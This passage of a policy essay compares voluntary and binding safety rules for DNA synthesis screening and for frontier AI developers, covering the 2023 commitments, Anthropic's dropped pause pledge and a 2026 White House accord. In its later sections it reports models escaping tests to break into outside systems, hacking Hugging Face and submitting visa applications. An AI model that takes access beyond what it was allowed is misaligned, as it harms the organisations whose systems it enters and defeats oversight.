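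He also says the guidance relied entirely on computers, which is too harsh. A company still had to follow up when the software flagged an order, and the guidance described the warning signs of a suspicious customer in more detail than the IGSC protocol did. Officials kept the list narrow because scientists could not yet say consistently which other genes were dangerous, and because it seemed illogical to restrict DNA from organisms that companies could legally ship whole.

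A participant at a January 2010 workshop warned that companies that had wanted fast, cheap screening would adopt the government's method, and that the rest would have to follow to stay competitive. Tucker expected officials to strengthen the draft in response. The final version, released in October 2010, had some improvements but kept the narrow list, and some people in the industry complained that it recommended less than they were already doing.

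Maurer reports that many executives then saw no need for further private standards, since their companies were already doing more than the government wanted, and that talks about stronger rules essentially stopped. He used the phrase "stalled security agenda" in the subtitle of his 2011 paper, *End of the Beginning or Beginning of the End?*. But his source for the claim that talks stopped is a personal communication from Fischer, whose association had just seen companies with most of the market choose a different code.

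The IASB had several plans at stake. It intended to certify suppliers every year and give them a seal for their websites. It was building a shared database of what dangerous genes do, so that screeners would not have to investigate the same sequence twice, and it was considering sending suppliers fake orders to see whether they noticed.

Later events support only part of Maurer's account. The IGSC did not publish a revised protocol until November 2017, eight years after the first, which fits the idea that officials had removed the pressure to improve. But suppliers did not lower their standards to the government's. Epstein and colleagues cite a 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a research organisation, that found pervasive compliance with the voluntary guidance, and the IGSC's 2017 protocol still went further than the guidance. The government's standard probably slowed the improvement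 of private standards without lowering them.

### Why the suppliers acted

Liability may explain why progress slowed after 2010. Before the guidance, a supplier sued after an attack would have had no official standard to cite in its defense. Tucker argues that following government-approved guidelines amounts to due diligence and gives a company considerable legal protection. Under a negligence rule, a firm has a strong reason to meet the standard and almost none to exceed it, so a modest standard can discourage stronger precautions. The effect was probably small, though, because misused DNA is hard to trace to its maker.

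The small number of firms clearly helped. About 50 companies sold gene-length DNA in 2010, and five of them could settle a protocol for most of the market in a few private meetings. But the consortium of 2006 had only seven members and still faded away because nobody was paid to run it. The five large suppliers also couldn't make the others follow their protocol, and Tucker writes that even one company that stays out "reduces security everywhere".

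Tucker hoped that customers would deal with the suppliers that did not screen. Price competition was driving smaller suppliers out of business, and he expected the survivors to depend on big drug companies and research institutions that could insist on screening. Most of the market did become concentrated, but IFP now counts roughly 200 companies, four times Tucker's figure, so the threshold in the formal model of customer pressure has become harder to reach. Tucker also thought that no supplier could gain much by skipping such a cheap precaution. But according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the preamble to the new American policy says that responsible firms have had to compete against others that skip safeguards.

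The prospect of regulation mattered to the suppliers, but it is hard to call it a threat by 2009. The companies that organised in 2006 had the recent smallpox law in mind. From 2007, however, officials were working on voluntary guidelines, and they talked to the industry often enough to keep those guidelines broadly compatible with the industry's own codes. No law was imminent when the five large suppliers hurried to announce their protocol, so they may have done so to influence the guidance rather than to prevent legislation.

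The remaining explanation is conviction. Blue Heron checked its customers before there was any consortium to join, and after the anthrax letters of 2001 it also volunteered to test new software for checking sequences. The people who ran the 2006 consortium did so without pay. No customer is known to have demanded any of this. Blue Heron's managers may have been more afraid of supplying the next attacker than idealistic, but they chose to act on that fear when others did not. Individuals like these can explain who went first, but they explain less well why companies with more than 80% of the market followed. Those companies' decision must have been easier because the code restricted about 1% of sales and so threatened very little profit, as the mainstream-firm argument predicts.

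### Who screens now

The IGSC still exists and now has members beyond its founders. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that the Chinese suppliers BGI and Tsingke have joined and attest that they screen orders, although China has no national rules on screening. Mehta and Hopkins also found that by 2024 major suppliers commonly screened their orders, but smaller ones did so inconsistently.

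Blue Heron, now part of Eurofins, publishes an attestation, which is a company's own statement, on its *Sequence Screening* page. The page describes the IGSC's guidelines as compliant with an executive order that President Trump has since withdrawn. This shows how little a customer can learn from such a statement, though it isn't evidence of how well the company screens.

Coverage also depends on whether one counts orders or companies. The expert estimate that suppliers screen 80% of orders could be true even if few suppliers screen. If ten large companies out of 200 filled 80% of all orders, and only those ten screened, coverage would be 80% by orders but 5% by companies. The share of companies matters to malicious buyers because they can look for a supplier that doesn't screen. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, published by the funder Sentinel Bio, Monrad and colleagues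 (2026) say that by 2030 they want more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

Independent evidence about performance is only beginning to accumulate. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published a comparison of screening tools in 2025, and Mehta and Hopkins call the agency's work on benchmarks encouraging. This is good news about the software, but it cannot show whether a busy supplier acts on what the software finds.

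### Standards that an inspector could enforce

Even a supplier willing to screen orders has to decide which sequences are dangerous, with little help from governments. If it is too cautious, it loses legitimate customers, but if it is too relaxed, a regulator may later disagree and punish it. In *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, Beal and Alexanian (2025) argue that suppliers in this position have good reason to oppose strict enforcement, even if they support screening.

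They propose enforcing what experts already agree on. An industry-led group, the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, sorts sequences into clearly harmless, clearly dangerous, and disputed or uncertain. When the IGSC analysed sets of test sequences, experts agreed about roughly 76% of them and disagreed about only 5%. There was too little research to judge the rest. An inspector could therefore penalise a supplier for missing a clearly dangerous sequence without first resolving the disputed or uncertain ones.

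Beal and Alexanian propose three stages for the United States. Suppliers would first show that they have a working screening system, then meet performance standards for it, and finally take part in continuous improvement, with an anomaly-reporting system like aviation's. They expect each stage to create support for the next. Once most suppliers have paid to meet a voluntary standard, they benefit from a law that forces the others to meet it.

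This reverses the usual theory, in which firms write a code to prevent a law. It also fits what suppliers now say. In 2021 a technology trade group in Maryland opposed a state bill on screening, arguing that the matter needed federal regulation rather than a patchwork of state laws. Since then, Twist and Ginkgo, two American biotechnology companies, have endorsed federal bills.

Under the proposal, companies would help define what counts as clearly dangerous, and they have an interest in keeping the list short, a weakness the IASB would have recognised. Beal and Alexanian reply that governments lack the capacity to judge sequences one by one, and that officials who focus on security would probably restrict too much legitimate research. By September 2025 the consortium had released its first standards intended for enforcement, and voluntary testing by outside organisations began the next month.

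The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) included screening in its 2024 standard for the production and quality control of synthetic genes. Mehta and Hopkins think suppliers would benefit from a single certificate that many countries recognise. But ISO standards are voluntary unless a customer or a government requires them.

### From guidance to binding rules

Governments have begun to ask. The table shows the main rules in force or under discussion in late 2026.

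| Place | Measure | Whom it binds | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy of 5 November 2026 | Buyers with federal life-science funding | Full force in October 2027 |
| United States | Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act | All suppliers selling to US customers | Before Congress |
| European Union | Biotech Act | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | Proposed; adoption expected in 2027 |
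| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of October 2024 | Nobody | Published |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Suppliers | Stalled over rules on genetically modified organisms |

An earlier American framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screened, starting in April 2025. In May of that year President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline by 15 months. The new policy will take full effect almost 21 years after the government's advisers recommended tying research money to screening.

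The Nuclear Threat Initiative explains that, under the new policy, suppliers need certification to sell to federally funded buyers. Suppliers must use screening software that NIST has verified, check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will maintain the list of worrying sequences and test suppliers itself. This is close to what the IASB was planning in 2010, but with a government agency in place of a trade association.

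The penalties fall on the buyers. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Unlike a judgment-proof supplier, a university with hundreds of millions in grants has much to lose, so it has a reason to care which supplier its scientists use. Most customers have lacked such a reason.

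Federal grantees and contractors made up a very large share of American customers for synthetic genes, according to the Venter Institute's 2015 report. Mehta and Hopkins put the United States at 30–40% of worldwide purchasing, and estimate that American rules for the whole market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders. But the current policy does not require suppliers to screen their private customers as a condition of serving federal ones, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, so the US government has not used its full leverage as a major customer. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding.

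Biosecurity experts cautiously welcomed the policy. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford, who calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts NIST will have the money to do so much so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes suppliers will respond by screening everyone. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins thinks screening is necessary but would like more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would help in any pandemic, natural or not.

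Congress could extend the rules to private buyers. In January, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would direct the Secretary of Commerce to write regulations. The American Enterprise Institute's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* says the bill provides for audits and for tests that imitate a malicious buyer. A law would be harder to undo than the present policy, which a later president could change.

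The European proposal would fine suppliers up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue. Such a fine can work even where liability fails, because inspectors can impose it before anyone is hurt and don't have to trace DNA after an attack. Suppose a supplier with annual revenue of €10 million saves €50,000 a year by not screening. At the maximum fine of €500,000, screening is cheaper if inspectors would otherwise catch the supplier more than one year in ten, even though the fine is far smaller than the cost of a pandemic.

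Britain still relies on guidance, although Hovde and colleagues cite an analysis for the UK in which screening yielded roughly £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. In the United States, some public buyers have used the industry's code instead of writing a new one. A 2022 California law requires the state university system to adopt purchasing guidance for synthetic genes and to consider the IGSC's criteria in doing so.

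A binding law would give established suppliers a commercial advantage, because large companies can absorb the cost of compliance more easily. Mehta and Hopkins warn that regulation could entrench these companies, and suggest that a competitive market in outside screening services would help, since small suppliers could buy their checks instead of building their own systems.

Scholars at the Foundation for American Innovation helped to organise the open letter of June 2026 in favour of mandatory screening. Its signatories include leaders of American DNA manufacturers, who would have to obey the law they are asking for, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. The AI executives have reason to worry that their products will make biological weapons easier to design, but the law would bind DNA suppliers and cost AI companies almost nothing.

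## Frontier AI: what companies have promised, kept and changed

The AI executives who asked Congress in June 2026 to impose legal requirements on DNA suppliers run companies whose own safety rules are still mostly voluntary. Those rules cover frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Developers have written their own policies and made promises to governments. In July 2023, seven companies agreed to eight commitments with the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

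Some of the commitments involved outside oversight. But as the journalists O'Brien and Miller noted at the time, the details did not include who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. A group of university researchers carried out the most thorough check two years later.

### Scoring the 2023 promises

The companies promised to test models before release, share information about risks, and protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its owner's safeguards. The companies also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-made images and sound, publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and support work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

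*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. The researchers looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. The two scorers agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team discussed the rest.

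| Company | Share of the 30 questions with a yes |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon and Meta | 67% each |
| Average of all 16 companies | 53% |
| Apple (lowest) | 13% |

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was about 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure.) Some of the zeros are less alarming because a few of the companies hardly develop models. Rewards for reporting flaws scored next lowest, at 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let a federal institute test their models directly.

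The companies did best on labelling AI-made images and sound, averaging 92%. But half of them made no such models and so had nothing to label. The other eight averaged 84%.

These scores measure disclosure, but only one of the eight commitments obliged companies to publish anything. A company that did 25 of the 30 things and published evidence of 15 would score 50%, the same as a company that did only 15 and published evidence of them all. Companies also sometimes have good reason to keep things secret, especially how they guard their weights. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company disclosed something on each of the weight-security questions, so the others could probably have said more.

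The scores can also be too generous. Meta received a yes for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting abusive material there.

It is even harder to tell whether the commitments changed what companies did. All 16 companies published what their models could do, but they also do that to sell the models. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' trade association, scored 74% on average, compared with 41% for the other companies. Membership itself helped them on one question, about sharing information on risks, but that explains at most 3 percentage points of the gap. The larger developers may have had more safety work to report before they made the commitments or joined the forum, a problem that also made Responsible Care hard to evaluate.

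### Seoul, and Anthropic's promise to pause

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made a promise that was easier to check. Twenty organisations agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the Paris summit in February 2025, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The signatories listed in *New voluntary commitments* include Zhipu of China and Samsung of South Korea. Each organisation was to decide what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. By March 2025 twelve of the twenty had published a framework, according to METR, which evaluates AI models.

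Signatories could change their approach later if they publicly explained why. Since 2023, Anthropic had promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready, whatever its competitors did. Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that it dropped this promise in February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development only if it led the field and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

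Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. If it were two months ahead of its nearest competitor and paused for six months, the competitor would catch up after two. The pause would delay the most capable model by at most two months, and that model would then belong to another company. If Anthropic were already behind, its pause would not delay the most capable model at all.

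That reasoning is sound but incomplete. A leading company that stopped work and explained why would give legislators and competitors information they could not easily get otherwise. And if every company will stop only when the rest do, none will. A fixed threshold would also have provided a single moment that raised the alarm. Chris Painter of METR told Perrigo that danger might now build up gradually without such a moment.

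Other critics were harsher. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The organisers also cited the February decision, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026). Anthropic's original promise was easy to honour while its safeguards were keeping up, but it was most likely to become difficult in a close race, when outsiders would most want the company to honour it.

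### From a call for a slowdown to an accord

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a different remedy in July 2026, an American organisation, funded mostly by the industry, that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that by mid-September the three companies were working on the idea together. Their model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees American brokers.

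That body has powers no AI company has yet offered to accept. Federal law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join it. It can fine members or bar them from the business, and a government agency supervises it. Without a similar law, an AI body could test only the models that companies chose to submit, and a developer that disliked the results could leave.

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. Small DNA suppliers had the same worry about the five large companies that wrote a screening protocol in private.

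On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for slower AI development. Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported him. But President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia called predictions of disaster irresponsible.

On 29 September, Trump, Huang and Amodei signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for all AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) lists the signing companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The text fits on one page, with the signatures on another.

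Each company agreed to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and after release. The monitoring should cover biological, chemical and hacking risks, including the risk that a model breaks into other systems on its own. An internal team and an independent external auditor or evaluator each check that the monitoring works. A committee of independent directors receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

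The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The accord does not limit how capable a model may become or how fast a company may build it, so Huang could sign without accepting Amodei's slowdown.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed on the text, according to The Next Web's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026). Both companies had made the 2023 commitments. They also rent computing power to other developers and sell those developers' models to businesses, so they could have required those developers to follow the accord as a condition of doing business. All six signers of the accord are American, whereas the Seoul signatories came from several continents.

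*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites a source who said the idea came from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta after a conversation at a state dinner. The Next Web adds that the conversation was with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, and that Huang helped gather support. These accounts rely on unnamed sources, five for Politico and three for Semafor, but they broadly agree. A company that would have to follow the rules therefore wrote the first draft.

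### Deadlines, auditors and the cost of a breach

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It had no deadlines, and Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing it.

Five days later Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. He put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in charge (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). A State Department spokesman said the task force took its first "action" because an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). By mid-October the task force had told laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work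 with a 120-day clock*).

On 3 December the task force met the six companies, which now include SpaceX in place of xAI, which it owns, and agreed dates. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies will also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then.

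*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have no deadline for the auditors to finish. If a first audit takes six months and a company releases a new model every two months, it will release three models before its board sees the audit report. Each company also chooses and pays its own auditor and is audited against its own standards. The auditor reports to the board, and none of the four layers of control requires anyone to publish the auditor's findings.

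The table compares the accord with the earlier promises and with two laws that cover some of the same ground.

| Measure | Voluntary? | Who checks | Stated penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 White House commitments | Yes | Nobody officially | None |
| 2024 Seoul commitments | Yes | Nobody officially | None |
| 2026 accord | Yes | Internal team, hired auditor and board committee | None |
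| California's frontier AI law | No | State officials | Up to $1 million per violation |
| European Union's AI Act | No, for models sold there | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue for developers of general-purpose models |

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. But its penalties are small for companies of this size. If delaying a release by a week would cost a company $100 million, a $1 million penalty would cost it as much as about 100 minutes of delay. A European fine of 3% of annual revenue is harder to ignore because it equals eleven days' revenue.

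A company that signed the accord but ignored it might still be sued. The FTC can sue a company that deceives consumers about its practices, and shareholders can sue a listed company that misleads them. Either case would depend on somebody finding out that the company had ignored the accord, probably from a former employee or after an accident.

The accord still improves on the 2023 commitments in some respects. Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, fit the companies that make them and allow the public to verify them. The accord names the bodies that each company must set up, and the task force has added dates. Anybody can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor, but it will be much harder to learn whether the auditor is any good. The accord does less to fit commitments to each company, since Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, has accepted the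 same controls as companies that mainly build models.

### What moved the companies

The wording of the accord is strong evidence that safety incidents led to it. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, after reaching the internet from a test. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents. Infosecurity Magazine connects these disclosures to the accord's promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The other three signers made none of these disclosures. They may have joined because the public would blame the whole industry for such incidents, though none has said so publicly.

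Public fear put at least as much pressure on the White House as on the companies. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump, tech executives release 'morally binding' accord* (2026) describes local opposition to data centres, the buildings of computers that train and run AI, as a political problem for Republicans before the elections of 3 November. The accord gave the president something to show voters five weeks before the elections. That would explain why he wanted a signing ceremony, but not why competitors agreed to hire auditors.

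By then, the threat of a new federal law was weak. In June, two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had circulated a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act. OpenAI published its own proposal the same week (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*), and a Senate committee also planned to consider legislation (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*). But Duball reports that Trump still opposed a federal law and that Johnson thought agreement in Congress was "elusive". The accord may have grown out of a conversation with Johnson, who as Speaker has great influence over which bills the House votes on, but that does not establish that he and Zuckerberg made a bargain.

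The government had shown in June that it could act without a new law. According to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), the government effectively took two Anthropic models off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company to improve their security before allowing them back. The same month, Trump signed an order under which developers may give the government access to new models for up to 30 days (CGTN, 2026). That access is voluntary, but a developer that has seen officials withdraw a competitor's product has good reason to offer it. The same reasoning could have led companies to sign the accord, although none has said so.

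State and European laws probably made the accord easier for companies to sign. A company that already has to write a safety framework for California and assess severe risks for the European Commission takes on little extra work by promising similar controls in Washington. Its leaders may also hope that a federal arrangement will eventually replace the state laws. OpenAI has asked for federal rules, and wrote in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that governments, rather than companies acting alone, must ultimately decide on safeguards. A company can say this more easily when no law is close to passing, but OpenAI's statement is now on record.

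The companies' fear of lawsuits is better documented. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a legal group brought a class action against OpenAI under a California computer-crime law. Duball also cites the prospectus for Anthropic's planned sale of shares, which warns investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", though lawyers tend to list every conceivable risk in such documents because a company can get into trouble for leaving one out. A developer could still use an external audit as evidence in court that it had been careful. Insurers, who played a large part in nuclear safety, could use such an audit too, but the accord does not require anyone to buy insurance.

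Investors push companies towards both caution and speed. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". On the day of the accord, Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu adds that OpenAI was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion in private funding. People who buy shares at those prices are paying for rapid growth, and an audit that slowed a release would hurt them in the short run.

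No large customer is known to have asked for the accord. Businesses that use these models might reasonably worry about an AI agent breaking into somebody else's computers, since they could face the consequences. The government may be the technology's most obvious anchor customer, but it has not made the accord a condition of buying AI. Nvidia probably has more leverage over developers than any other company. It sells chips to most of them and could in principle refuse to supply those that don't hire auditors. But it would lose sales, and a joint refusal with the other signers would invite an antitrust case.

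Safety codes usually burden frontier firms the most, but this one restricts no frontier work, which helps explain why the six frontier firms signed it. A company can hire an auditor, appoint a team and convene a committee for a tiny fraction of what it spends on one large model. Signing therefore gives little indication of whether these companies would accept a limit on what they build.

### When a safety agreement looks like a cartel

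American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to slow development could easily look like one, because customers would wait longer for better products while the companies saved money on research.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's call for a slowdown, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). Executives who say similar things in public have not necessarily agreed to anything, so the subscribers will probably need better evidence. Even a weak case can worry a company's lawyers, because plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

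If 10 million subscribers could show that a joint slowdown had cost them $20 each, their $200 million in losses would be tripled and the companies would owe $600 million. A company that broke California's safety law once would owe at most $1 million. On these figures, a cautious lawyer would worry much more about companies agreeing to slow down than about one of them breaking the safety law.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety without this risk. Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. They can both be right, because the risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Companies can usually tell each other about a dangerous flaw, or adopt a common method for testing models, without reducing competition much. An agreement on release dates or a maximum model size is much closer to a cartel. Companies that jointly refused to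 deal with a developer outside their scheme would risk breaking antitrust law, as the garment makers did in the 1941 case.

The safety measures with the least legal risk are also the ones a company could mostly carry out alone. The case for a waiver is strongest for a joint pause, which Anthropic said it needed when it dropped its promise to pause alone. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett similarly argued for letting competitors agree on pollution limits.

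But a waiver could also protect an agreement whose real purpose was to keep smaller developers out, as Gomez fears. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this and published their answers in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. With guidance, companies could know in advance which discussions are safe, and courts could still condemn the rest. This would probably be enough for shared tests and incident reports, but perhaps not for a pause, because customers can sue despite a regulator's opinion.

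The accord avoids most of this difficulty by having each company hire its own auditor and set its own internal standards. The planned meetings on common standards are riskier, and the president's signature does not exempt them from antitrust law. The FTC chairman's place on the task force may reassure the companies, since his agency enforces that law, but he cannot stop a private lawsuit.

### A first draft of a law, or a substitute for one

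Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start", and Amodei used the same words. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, writing for the free-market Cato Institute, calls it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, while noting that other questions remain open. (The accord also goes by the name "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".)

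Voluntary measures have led to firmer ones before. The biologists at Asilomar agreed on precautions that soon became conditions of federal funding, and some of the DNA companies that began screening voluntarily now want a law that would make their competitors do it too. The six signers could likewise want Congress to treat everyone alike once they are paying for auditors and Microsoft and Amazon are not. Legislators would also find it easier to require audits that companies had already tried than to invent a system.

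It would help if everyone agreed on the terms. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares American state bills, the EU's AI Act and companies' own frameworks. It finds that they are converging in broad outline but still differ on key definitions and scope, and that such details have often held up legislation. Regular meetings between the signers could settle some of these differences, but if only the companies took part, they would settle them in their own favour.

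Critics expect the accord to take the place of a law. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu reads this as a claim that the job was done. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the danger. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, another advocacy group, had already said of the June order that voluntary frameworks were not enough. He wants the government to be able to block the release of a model that threatens national security.

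The chemical industry's experience supports the critics' worry, because its Responsible Care program reassured people without clearly reducing pollution. Frontier developers have promised independent auditors much sooner than Responsible Care's members did. But if the promise alone calms the public, legislators will feel less pressure to find out whether the audits are any good. Secrecy makes this more likely, and the administration has also kept its framework for testing new models from the public. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "secret, voluntary rules" cannot govern so important a technology.

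How much harm the accord does by delaying a law depends on how likely a law was to pass without it. In models of pre-emption, a voluntary measure is most useful when legislation might well fail anyway. In September 2026 the president opposed a federal law on frontier AI and Congress had not agreed on one, so the accord probably displaced little that autumn. It could do more harm later if a new Congress were ready to legislate and the companies cited their auditors as proof that no law was needed.

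The audits could help to settle this disagreement. If an auditor found a serious fault and the company held back a model because of it, the accord would have done something that the 2023 and Seoul commitments have not visibly done. If several models escaped from their tests in 2027 after passing every audit, legislators would have a strong reason to stop relying on auditors the companies choose. Under the accord as it stands, the directors would see an auditor's findings, but the public would see them only if the company published them.
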